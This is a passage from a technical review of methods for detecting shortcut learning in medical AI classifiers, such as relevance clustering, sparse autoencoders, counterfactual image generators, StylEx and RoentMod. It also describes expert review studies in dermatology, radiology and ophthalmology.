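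The researchers compared the two versions on a melanoma classifier. Grouping maps of the input picked out the images with a round black microscope border, which always appears in about the same place, but the images with rulers were scattered across the plot. When the researchers grouped the internal relevance scores instead, the ruler images formed a group, and the group for the black border included more varied examples.

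A related method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), models the same internal scores as a mixture of overlapping clusters and treats the centre of each cluster as a typical way of reaching the prediction. SpRAy's users usually look for unusual groups, but PCX also describes the common ones, which matters for shortcuts that affect much of a class.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using small datasets with a very strong link between cue and label. They examined whether its clusters could be used to assign each image to the right subgroup. Many repair methods need these subgroup labels, and the researchers knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand. They concluded that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. An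 auditor has an easier task, because they can notice that a group exists even if some images are misplaced. Imbalance is still a concern, because the auditor needs the rare cases that break the pattern, such as a collapsed lung without a drain, to see the harm.

### Grouping features instead of cases

An auditor can arrange relevance scores in a table with a row for each case and a column for each internal feature. While SpRAy compares the rows, relevance clustering compares the columns, so that two features are close if they contribute to the same predictions. A program plots the features as points in a plane, and a person or an outlier-detection algorithm picks out the unusual ones. To learn what a feature responds to, the person looks at the images in which it contributed most. The number of points depends on the size of the network layer, not on the number of cases the hospital has.

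DORA (data-agnostic representation analysis) does not need a set of cases. For each feature, it generates images that activate that feature as strongly as possible and records how strongly every other feature responds. It then places features with similar response patterns close together. This would suit an auditor who has the model but no suitable patient images, although the method also works with real images.

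Both methods treat each neuron (an individual unit of the network) as a feature, but several neurons may respond to the same pattern, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns. Principal-direction search instead looks for combinations of neurons, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. In the version by Neuhaus and colleagues that Pahde and colleagues describe, the software keeps the top 128 directions and ranks them by how confidently the model classifies reference images that lie along each one. People then judge which directions represent something irrelevant to the task. The directions are statistical groupings, so a given shortcut may not have a direction of its own, and a cue that affects few images may contribute too little variation to reach the top 128.

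### Which method found which artefact

Pahde and colleagues tried several of these methods on 25,331 skin images, 10,662 endoscopy images, 28,878 chest X-rays and 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs). The images already contained cues such as rulers, plasters, pacemakers and the insertion tubes used in endoscopy. They also added one artificial cue to a single class in each dataset: a black circle in 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp in 10% of endoscopy images showing disease, extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart, and one second of constant signal in half of the ECGs with a thickened heart muscle.

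A model may not use a planted cue, so the researchers also tested the models with the cue added to every test case. One skin model's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%. The ECG model's overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but it wrongly detected thickened heart muscle in 43% of patients without the condition, up from almost none.

The table lists six of the cues and what each method showed. "Coherent" means the affected cases or features were close together but not separate from the rest.

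| Cue | Grouping cases by internal relevance | Relevance clustering of features | PCX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black circle, skin (planted) | Outlying groups | Outlying | Found |
| Timestamp, endoscopy (planted) | Outlying group | Coherent | Found |
| Insertion tube, endoscopy | Coherent | Coherent | Found |
| Pacemaker, chest X-ray | Outlying group | Outlying | No clear pattern |
| Brightness, chest X-ray (planted) | Outlying group | Not found | Found |
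| Constant signal, ECG (planted) | Coherent | Outlying | Found |

No method made every cue obvious. Grouping the features failed for the brightness cue, partly because a person looking at the example images saw only chest X-rays, some lighter than others, with nothing specific to recognise. DORA was tested only on the skin model, where it found features for rulers and white hair.

The ECG result shows why a dominant shortcut may not look like an outlier. The planted signal was in half of the recordings in its class, so the model treated half of the class in the same way. PCX identified this as one of the model's main ways of recognising thickened heart muscle, covering the same proportion, 50%, of the class's test recordings. A group that large is not unusual, so an auditor who inspected only the outlying groups could miss the shortcut with the widest effect. Looking at a few examples from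 the largest groups as well would add little work.

Not every outlying group is a shortcut. Relevance clustering also picked out a "blueish tint" in the melanoma images. The tint could come from a camera, but dermatologists also regard some blue colouring as a sign of melanoma, so someone with clinical training has to look at the examples. The researchers recommend that model developers and clinical experts do this together.

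These experiments show what the methods can reveal to people who already know the cue. The researchers had planted four of the six cues in the table and had labels for a fifth, the pacemakers, and they marked the affected groups on the plots. A blind test, with reviewers looking for an unknown cue among all the groups, would better measure how much expert time the methods save. Once a reviewer has identified a few affected images, software can use them to fit a concept direction and retrieve similar ones.

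### Typical patches and written descriptions

In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) also give the reviewer a written description of each group. Their method is for vision transformers, networks that split an image into square patches and compare the patches with one another. It uses labelled images that the model was not trained on.

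The software represents each image by the average of its patches' activations in the last layer, reduces this to 50 numbers and divides the images into two clusters with k-means. It takes the 20 images closest to each cluster's centre. Then it looks for the patches that best distinguish one cluster from the other. Every patch has a key, a list of numbers that the transformer uses to determine how strongly patches influence one another. The score of a patch p is the average distance between its key and the keys of all patches in the other cluster:

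P(p) = (1 / |C_other|) × Σ ‖K(p) − K(q)‖, summed over the patches q in the other cluster

LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, describes each of the 200 highest-scoring patches in a few words. Another language model condenses the descriptions into one sentence suggesting what the shortcut might be. For knee X-rays, one suggestion was the frequent appearance of "L" and "R" with the number 14.

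An expert then chooses the cluster that seems to represent a shortcut. The researchers consider this step crucial, partly because what counts as a shortcut depends on the task. They also provide an automatic rule that favours clusters in which most examples belong to one class and the model confidently predicts that class for the others too. For example, it would favour a cluster of knee X-rays with markers if most of the knees were healthy and the model confidently classified the few arthritic ones as healthy too. The rule always selects a cluster, even if the model has no shortcut, so the selection isn't evidence of one.

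To repair the model, the software finds patches with keys similar to the suspicious ones, deletes them from each image and retrains the last layer on the remaining patches. This is relevant to an audit because it tests the diagnosis, since deleting patches that had nothing to do with the model's errors should not help. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Images | Before | Patches deleted | Patches deleted and last layer retrained |
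| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Cartons and storage chests | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy rose too, for example from 76.5% to 81.0% on the knee X-rays. In the skin images, the software deleted at least one patch from 90% of the images with a plaster and from only 5% of those without. Each repair took about two minutes or less on a laptop, and the repairs outperformed three established methods that use subgroup labels. All these results came from using the automatic rule, so they don't measure how well an expert would have chosen.

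The shortcuts were also ones that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Half of the benign skin images in the training set had coloured plasters, compared with 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones. The researchers made those 10 artificially and pasted plasters onto the malignant images in the test set. They added "L" and "R" markers to 50% of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. Earlier work had reported that Chinese watermarks are common on the carton images. Each dataset had one strong cue, so two clusters were a natural choice. Even so, the clustering put only 76% of the skin images in the right cluster, according to the supplement to *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*. Selecting typical patches made up for much of this, as all 200 patches from the suspect skin cluster showed a plaster.

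Results were more complicated on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the method found shirt collars, neckties, jewellery and other cues associated with men or women. Suppressing one cue led the model to use another, as DeGrave had suspected of the COVID-19 models. A hospital's images are more likely to contain several cues the model can switch between, as CelebA does, than a single one like a planted marker.

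The researchers recruited 50 participants to test whether the descriptions were useful to people. For each dataset, participants read a description of the task and one suggestion from each of three language models, then chose the suggestion most likely to describe a shortcut, without seeing any images. On average they were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. Chance accuracy was this high because more than one suggestion was often correct.

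Experts may score below 91.2% in an audit, although Kuhn and colleagues regard that figure as a lower bound because experts would also see the images. The study's task was easier than an audit. The researchers had checked that a correct answer was always available, and they took the suggestions only from the cluster that the automatic rule had selected, so participants never had to conclude that a cluster contained no shortcut. The language models did not help to rule out shortcuts either, because the prompt asked them to identify one and they did so for the other cluster too. One suggested that a "repeated pattern of bones or shadowy shapes" might be a shortcut in the knee X-rays. The study shows that people can recognise a written description of an irrelevant cue, but not whether they can reject a plausible but wrong description, which other experiments address more directly.

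### Changing one property at a time

*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes an older design that shows a person how images change along a single dimension. Like G-AUDIT, it examines datasets instead of deployed models, but it doesn't need recorded attributes. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from the list. The lists in this study had 10 or 32 numbers, and the training method encouraged each number to represent a separate property, such as colour or size.

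The software ranks the numbers by how strongly they relate to the label. One measure is the largest distance between a number's distributions in any two classes. Another is the sum of the weights that a simple classifier, trained on the list, gives to each number. For each of the highest-ranked numbers, the software produces a latent traversal. It takes an image, changes that number from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset while keeping the others fixed, and reconstructs the image at each step. A human judge then decides whether the property that changes across the images is a valid feature or a shortcut.

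In all six datasets tested, the shortcut was among the top three numbers on both measures, so a judge would have had only a few series to look at. In the COVID-19 X-rays, the patient's position changed across the series, which agrees with what DeGrave and colleagues found by moving the shoulders. The method also found that bad lemons in a lemon-grading dataset tended to be photographed from closer up, a shortcut the researchers believe nobody had reported before. Attribution maps are poorly suited to a cue like this because zoom affects the whole picture. In the CelebA images, the maps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes but didn't make it obvious that the classifier could be using gender.

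Separating the properties is hardest when there is a shortcut, because the shortcut and the real signal occur together. In the COVID-19 series, the lungs' appearance changed along with the patient's position, and a judge might have mistaken the combination for a sign of disease. The results also depend on settings such as the length of the list. Like G-AUDIT, the method can only suggest cues to test.

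### Cues that people cannot see

All the methods so far rely on somebody recognising what a group of images has in common, which fails for some demographic cues. For example, a network can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't point to the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which replaces visual recognition with a statistical test, so the auditor has to name the suspected attribute but doesn't have to recognise it in the images.

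The test compares three models. The first is the model under audit, such as one that detects fluid around the lungs. The second performs the same task but was trained on data in which the condition is equally common in men and women. The third predicts the patient's sex. For each model, the software makes attribution maps, divides them into regions and ranks the regions in every image by importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all the images to produce a single profile of the model.

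If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble that of the sex predictor. Some resemblance is expected anyway, since both models may depend on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the balanced model's profile can explain:

ρ = correlation(e_audited, e_sex)

Here e_audited and e_sex are the residuals of the two profiles after regression on the balanced model's profile. To test significance, the software shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often a shuffle produces a correlation at least as strong. It also maps how much each region contributed to the correlation.

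The researchers trained models on deliberately skewed data. In their 10,000 chest X-rays, 99.5% of the women had fluid around the lungs and 99.5% of the men did not. The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for photographs of faces, and 0.89 for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. But a simple classifier could recover sex from the representations of a model trained on balanced X-rays almost as well as from those of a model trained on skewed ones (AUCs of 0.909 and 0.924). This supports Brown and colleagues' point that encoding an attribute is different from using it, and suggests that OSCAR measures something closer to use.

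The test requires the attribute for every case, enough data to train two more models, and images that line up well enough for a region to show the same thing in each. The significance test may also be too lenient, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores and shuffling treats them as unrelated. The regional maps are more useful for some cues than others. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the implicated regions, one face model's worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%, but the equivalent X-ray model's rose only from 26% to 30%. They suggest that the effects of sex are spread across a chest X-ray, partly through the shadow of breast tissue. An expert would recognise little in such a map, but could still judge whether there is any good reason for the model to treat men and women differently.

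### Clinical notes and a language model as first reader

A model that reads clinical notes can learn shortcuts from templates, headings and stock phrases. To find these shortcuts, Mu and Chen (*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, 2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations for each word or word fragment as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 8,192. This limit encourages each feature to stand for a single recognisable idea, which reduces the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns.

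The researchers studied models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their dataset contained 49,832 discharge notes from intensive-care patients at one American hospital, about 1,830 of them followed by a death. There were thousands of features, too many for people to readily review by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for the first reading. For each feature, Gemini received the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly, described what they had in common, assigned a category and judged whether the idea was related to mortality.

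The software repeated this three times and treated a feature as an artefact only if all three runs classified it as formatting or a trace of anonymisation and as unrelated to mortality. All three runs agreed on whether a feature was an artefact 88–93% of the time, but agreement is easy because most features are clearly not artefacts. Of the features that at least one run called an artefact, only 44–51% were called artefacts by all three. Requiring agreement protects real medical concepts from removal, but it also means that an auditor should look at the disputed features. Agreement also does not show that a classification is correct, since the same language model can make the same mistake three times.

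The artefacts included line breaks, list markers, section dividers and the placeholders that replace names in anonymised notes. The placeholders are a particular concern for a deployed model, because a hospital's live notes contain real names instead. The researchers retrained the prediction models with the artefact features suppressed. In one setup this raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the visible artefacts from the notes beforehand raised it almost as much, to 0.855. In another setup suppression lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.867 to 0.864. The evidence that the flagged features harmed the models is therefore mixed, and all the notes came from the same hospital.

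The method's ranking of features for review may be its most useful part for an audit with few experts. For each feature, the software multiplies the activation by the rate at which the model's output changes in that feature's direction, then sums the products over the note. The total approximates how much the output would change if the feature were removed. On 30 notes, this ranking closely matched the one the researchers got by removing features (a rank correlation of 0.976). Scoring the full test set took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Experts could then concentrate on the few hundred most influential features.

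Clinicians have not yet checked the labels, and one published example suggests that they should. The researchers label a feature that pushes predictions towards death "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. But the passage they give for it elsewhere in the paper reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", followed by "drainage". That looks more like standard advice on when a discharged patient should call a doctor, which is the kind of stock text the method is meant to catch. A clinician who saw only the label would probably accept the feature as legitimate, so reviewers need to see the passages too.

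## Showing physicians counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a generated version of a real image, altered so that a model changes its prediction. Suppose a skin cancer model classifies a photograph of a mole as benign, but classifies a version with pinker skin around the mole as malignant. If nothing else changed, the model must be using the pinkness. A dermatologist can compare the two versions and judge whether the difference makes medical sense. A counterfactual shows the difference in a single case, whereas grouping methods such as SpRAy require a person to work out what many cases have in common. An auditor still needs counterfactuals for many cases to know whether the difference is typical.

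### Cues that have no location

Attribution maps work best for cues that have their own place in the image, such as the letters on an X-ray. A mole's darkness, texture and number of colours share the same pixels, so a map that highlights the mole doesn't show which of them mattered to the model. Lighting and colour balance, like the zoom in the lemon photographs, affect the whole image. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, who co-led the dermatology audit described below, said that maps suit dermatology poorly because textures and tones overlap.

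*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) says that saliency maps show where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) adds that these maps can't highlight the absence of a feature. For example, if a model treats hairless skin as a sign of melanoma, the image contains no hair to highlight.

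DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), tried three popular kinds of attribution map on skin cancer systems before turning to counterfactuals. One kind of map took about an hour of computing per image. The maps showed only that a system might be focusing on the lesion, and even this depended on the kind of map. Counterfactuals of the same images showed that darker pigment, redness and additional colours raised the system's score. The published comparison covers a few images and one system, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often maps fail.

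### A benign and a malignant version of each photograph

The audit that followed is the most detailed example of the approach. Its journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). For each system, the researchers trained a generator, a network that takes a real photograph and a target score and returns an altered photograph. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

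generator loss = L_real + 3 × L_same + L_score

L_real is low when a second network, called the discriminator, cannot distinguish the altered photograph from a real one. L_score is low when the audited system gives the altered photograph a score close to the target. L_same is low when the generator can turn the altered photograph back into the original, so it discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of the method gave L_same a weight of 100. The researchers lowered it to 3, where people could see the changes but the images still resembled the originals.

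The generator then made two versions of each photograph, one with a target score of 0.05 (benign) and one with a target of 0.95 (malignant). In one example, a phone app called Scanoma, whose threshold for calling a lesion malignant is 0.50, gave the original photograph 0.82, the benign version 0.08 and the malignant version 0.94. The benign version had lighter, more even pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. Reviewers compared the two versions with each other and not with the original, because a generator may leave the same slight blur or tint on everything it produces, and a flaw shared by both versions won't look like a difference between them.

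A generator can also mislead reviewers by changing a feature that doesn't affect the audited system's predictions. In the earlier method, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. If most photographs of melanomas contained a ruler, the generator could add one to make its malignant version more convincing, even if rulers had no effect on the system's predictions. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator so that a generated image only has to resemble some real image, whatever prediction that image received.

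They tested this change with a red dot. They trained a classifier on images without dots, so it was unlikely to depend on one. They then added a dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The generator with the old discriminator altered the dot, which could have led a reviewer to report a shortcut that didn't exist. The generator with the new discriminator did not change it. This test is useful for any auditor who plans to rely on generated images.

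### How two dermatologists reviewed 960 pairs

The researchers audited five systems, including two apps that anyone could download. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the audit, said in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that consumers "really don't know what they're getting" from such apps.

Training a generator requires the audited system's weights. The researchers could obtain them for the two apps because each download contained the network. The developers of several other well-known systems declined to share theirs. The researchers had to audit the 2018 version of ModelDerm, an academic system whose later version is approved for use in Europe. They trained the fifth system themselves, a smaller copy of a competition winner with three networks instead of the original 90.

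They used two sets of images, both limited to melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them. One contained 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The other contained 889 ordinary photographs. Each system needed a separate generator for each set, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. DeGrave considers it encouraging that fewer than 1,000 photographs were enough to train a generator, since few hospitals have large collections.

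A pair was usable only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the system's threshold and neither of two dermatologists rejected an image for visual flaws. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers kept a photograph only if its pairs passed for all five systems. This left 92 ordinary photographs, and the researchers included 100 dermoscopic images to get a similar number. With five systems, the 192 images gave 960 pairs.

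Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, independently reviewed the pairs. The software shuffled the systems and images together and randomised which version appeared on the left, so the reviewers did not know which system had produced a pair or which version it classified as malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed every difference they noticed and its direction, for example that image A had more hair than image B.

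For the first 100 pairs, the reviewers described the differences in their own words. The researchers then worked with them to group similar descriptions into a list, combining phrases such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines". For the remaining pairs, reviewers could choose descriptions from this list or write new ones. Free text lets reviewers report unexpected cues, while the list makes later reviews faster and their results easier to count. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, not counting the initial check for visual flaws.

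To summarise the notes, the researchers calculated how often reviewers recorded each difference in each direction:

score = times noted in that direction / (pairs × reviewers)

If two reviewers each examined 100 pairs and noted 84 times in total that the malignant version was pinker, the score would be 84/200, or 42%. The researchers assigned a difference to the benign or malignant side only if reviewers noted it more than twice as often in that direction as in the other.

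### What the systems used

For every system and both sets of images, reviewers most often noted a difference in the darkness of the lesion, which changed in most pairs. The malignant version was usually darker, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. All five systems also produced pairs that differed in the number of colours in the lesion, and the version with more colours was usually the one predicted to be malignant.

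Other differences varied by system, and the table lists some that stood out in the dermoscopic images. An atypical pigment network is an irregular mesh of pigmented lines, and a blue-white veil is a bluish area under a whitish haze. Dermatologists regard both as signs of melanoma.

| System | Type | Differences that stood out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model | Atypical pigment networks; patchiness; pinker skin on the benign side |
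| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model | Red "strawberry" pattern; visible skin grooves on the benign side |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Atypical pigment networks; visible skin grooves on the benign side; pinker skin on the malignant side |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Atypical pigment networks; patchiness; white spots; prominent pores |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of a competition winner | Blue-white veil; darker images; cooler colours |

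The systems disagreed most about the skin around the lesion. Brown spots there raised the score in some systems and lowered it in others. Hair was usually more prominent in the benign version of dermoscopic images, but in ordinary photographs it was sometimes more prominent in the malignant version. Daneshjou suggested that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which could explain the result for some ordinary photographs. The dermoscopic result would require the opposite pattern.

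Knowing that a system uses one of these cues doesn't settle whether it should. Colour balance is the easiest to judge because it depends on the camera and lighting, and the researchers consider its influence almost certainly undesirable. Hair and skin grooves are harder because they can indicate where on the body a lesion is. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure, which increases the risk of melanoma, but according to the preprint, no established diagnostic guideline mentioned them. In the thesis, DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles, so brown spots may be a legitimate sign. An auditor should therefore record the reason for each verdict so that others can revise it.

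The dermatologists and systems generally agreed about which version looked more malignant. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. ModelDerm's kappa values were negative on dermoscopic images and low on ordinary photographs. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both sets, although other systems were better at detecting melanoma. A system can also agree with dermatologists while relying on a shortcut. If the malignant version is both darker and pinker, a dermatologist may choose it because it is darker, while the system responds partly to its tint.

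The pairs also helped to explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of dark pigment and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy. Another false positive was harder to defend because the lack of a visible mesh pattern in the surrounding skin contributed to it. Only this second error suggests a shortcut, but an accuracy figure would count both as false positives.

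### Testing one cue on 20,260 images

The reviewers often noted that the two versions differed in pinkness, but they noted other differences too. To test pinkness separately, DeGrave and colleagues used software to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and measured how each system's output changed. They chose colour because they could alter it precisely. No available method could reliably add an atypical pigment network, for instance, without changing anything else.

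In line with the reviewers' notes, DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change for any system was in DeepDerm, whose scores fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move many borderline lesions across a threshold. The test also supported the reviewers' interpretation of pink skin as an effect of lighting or camera settings, since the software had tinted the whole image much as a camera does when it corrects colour.

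This is good evidence for one cue, and it suggests an efficient way to divide the work between experts and software. Dermatologists looked at 192 images to identify the cue, and software then tested it on more than 100 times as many without further expert time. Like the marker swap in the COVID-19 audit, the software test requires only the system's scores.

A similar test of brightness was inconclusive. Reviewers had often noted darker background skin in the malignant versions of ordinary photographs, especially for the SIIM-ISIC system. A system might be responding to the patient's skin tone or to poor lighting, and the generator can blend the two. Either would be a concern. Many cameras are designed to expose light skin correctly, so a system that depends on lighting could perform worse on dark skin even if skin tone itself did not affect its output. DeGrave changed image brightness to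 separate the two explanations, but the result varied with the method, so the thesis leaves any link to skin tone for further study.

### What a pair of images can miss

A difference that reviewers rarely mention may still have a strong effect, for example if it sharply alters the system's score but is hard to see. How often reviewers note a difference depends on how many images it could apply to, how readily the generator changes it, how sensitive the system is to it and how visible it is. DeGrave found that the two dermatologists typically agreed on whether a difference mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it occurred. If reviewers note a cue 42% of the time, that is a reason to test it, but it doesn't show that the cue accounts for 42% of the system's behaviour.

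Experts may be unable to name some cues, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. A reviewer's training also affects what they notice. A dermoscopy specialist, for example, might concentrate on pigment patterns and pay less attention to the background.

DeGrave suspects that their generator was unlikely to make large changes of shape, such as enlarging a lesion. The 192 images also contained few rare features, such as sutures, so the audit provides little information about them. Requiring every photograph to pass for all five systems may have excluded other unusual images, where a shortcut could do the most harm. The pairs also don't show whether two cues have a stronger effect together than separately. But when the researchers retrained a generator for Scanoma, the same main differences appeared, so they weren't accidents of one training run.

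### StylEx: one attribute at a time, with a wider panel

DeGrave and colleagues' generator could change several properties at once, so the dermatologists had to separate them. StylEx, a method from Google, is designed to separate them before experts see the images. Lang and colleagues applied it to eight prediction tasks using photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. The tasks included both ones familiar to clinicians, such as detecting cataracts, and unfamiliar ones, such as predicting smoking from photographs of the retina.

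The StylEx generator represents an image with 5,952 internal settings. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. They then raised and lowered each remaining setting on 1,000 images and counted how often the model's output moved by more than 0.15. They kept only settings that did this in roughly 10% of the images from both classes, or 20% from one, and that moved the output in a consistent direction. They adjusted the cut-off to leave about ten attributes for each model. Training one generator took eight days on four of Google's specialised chips.

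The panel included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a clinician for each type of image, either an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist. For each attribute, the panel saw five animations in which only that attribute changed. The clinicians described the change first, the social scientists added their comments, and then everyone reviewed all the notes and discussed them. The organisers did not force a consensus. In a summary with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list four possible verdicts: a known association, an association known in the literature that may need more statistical work, a new association, or a probable confounder or other bias.

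The wider panel helped explain the behaviour of a model that predicted low haemoglobin from eye photographs. Increasing one attribute, which the engineers described as eye makeup, made the model more likely to predict low haemoglobin. The medical expert pointed out that women wear makeup more often and tend to have lower haemoglobin. The model also predicted sex, and increasing the attribute made it more likely to predict that the patient was female, which supported this explanation. The panel identified the makeup more specifically as black eyeliner, and the social scientists questioned whether the result would hold for darker skin or other eyeliner colours.

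Clinical knowledge alone could also suggest the wrong explanation. A thicker pale ring around the cornea made the model less likely to predict high blood sugar. The medical experts had expected the opposite, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. Researchers familiar with the dataset suggested that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were healthier than usual. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age supported this.

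For a model that predicted race from chest X-rays, one attribute was the height of the collarbones. Collarbones usually look higher in X-rays taken from front to back at a hospital bedside. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they are hospitalised more often in the United States. In this dataset, however, bedside-type images made up 69% of X-rays from Black patients and 76% of X-rays from white patients. This difference could explain why higher collarbones made the model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The researchers regard this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not design StylEx to establish causes.

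The panel never discussed some attributes because, to save time, one expert in each field chose which to present, partly according to how clear and physiologically plausible they looked. This is sensible when looking for new medical signs but less suitable for finding shortcuts, which may well look implausible. Even when animations made a change visible, the experts sometimes couldn't describe or explain it. Lang and colleagues also warn that StylEx can work poorly on skin photographs because their backgrounds, distances and lighting vary widely.

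### RoentMod: adding a disease and watching the other predictions

With StylEx, the software finds the attributes and people interpret them. With *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a user instead names a finding, such as fluid in the lungs, and the software adds it to a real chest X-ray. The auditor then checks whether the model's scores for other diseases also rise. The software makes each edit without using the audited model, so this test needs only the model's scores. It also needs no new training and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

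The experts in this study checked the editing tool, not the audited models. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited X-rays without knowing which finding the user had requested. They judged 93% of the 800 images realistic. The requested finding was present in 89–99% of cases for six conditions. It appeared less often for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped those two conditions.

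They then took X-rays with no reported disease and made six versions of each, one for every remaining condition. They tested four models, including two foundation models (large, general-purpose models), ElixrB and Ark+. In all four, adding one condition changed the predictions for the others. ElixrB's predictions of pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions of every other condition by 20 to 58 points.

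Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use general signs of illness as shortcuts. This is plausible because sick patients often have several conditions, and a model can improve its average score by treating any one of them as evidence for the rest. But the test requires edits that change only the requested condition, and these edits often changed more. For most conditions, 35–50% of the edited images showed an enlarged heart that nobody had requested, and the figure was 92% for images with added fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images would often have been correct. The unrequested changes don't explain as well why predictions also rose for conditions that the readers rarely saw, such as a hernia in images with added fluid.

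The editor may also make changes that radiologists cannot see but a model can detect. An auditor could partly check for this by running images through the editor without requesting any disease, then measuring how much the model's predictions change. Mixing real X-rays into the readers' images would also be useful. The study's readers saw only edited ones, which may have made their ratings of realism too generous.

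When the researchers trained a new model on both real and edited images, most of the unwanted rises disappeared. But each edited image contained only one added disease, and the new model began to underestimate the chance of a second. Although this fault was smaller than the original one, it shows that a repair can introduce a new shortcut, so an auditor should repeat the test afterwards.

### Generated counterexamples and a yes-or-no question

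Bender and colleagues' method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, gives the reviewer a simpler task. Software alters an image until the model changes its prediction. The reviewer, called the "teacher", then compares the original and altered images and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it hasn't, the software adds the altered image to the training data with the original image's label and retrains the model. The reviewer needs to understand the subject but doesn't have to name the shortcut.

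One dataset contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles, the structures that hold developing eggs, from rat ovaries. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells around the egg and tend to be larger. A rule based only on size would classify 82% of the images correctly. To change the original model's prediction, the software mainly changed the follicle's size. A biologist shown the original and altered images could see that the cell layers were the same and reject the change. An attribution map would probably highlight the follicle whether the model relied on its size or its cell layers.

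The design includes a person as the teacher, but most of the experiments used a second network trained on data without the artificial link between cue and label. The researchers chose an automated teacher partly because having a person judge thousands of images is impractical. With the network as teacher, average accuracy across the four groups defined by label and cue rose from 65.9% to 83.9% on the follicles and from 55.3% to 78.7% on slides of possible cancer. Few auditors would have such a network, and one who did might be better off using it in place of the faulty model.

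The experiment with a human teacher used only artificial pictures of a square against a background, and the task was to classify the square's brightness. The person accepted or rejected changes on a simple screen. One round of this feedback improved the model, though less than the automated teacher did. A teacher who answered at random reduced the model to guessing, so the improvement came from the answers and not just from the additional images. But judging a square's brightness requires no expertise, and the experiment does not show how accurately a pathologist would judge altered images of tissue.

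The share of changes that the teacher accepts could be useful in an audit even if nobody retrains the model. Bender and colleagues use it to choose between versions of a model, because ordinary validation data may contain the same shortcut as the training data. An auditor could estimate the share from a modest sample of pairs. A low share would suggest that the model often changes its answer when the disease has not changed.

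A high share would be less informative, because a weak generator may never alter the cue that matters. On the square pictures, accuracy stayed at 51.1% with two older generators but rose to 94.5% with the one the researchers preferred. They attribute such failures partly to a bias towards changing few pixels, which makes a generator likely to leave a shortcut in the background unchanged.

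## How well people judge whether a candidate is a shortcut

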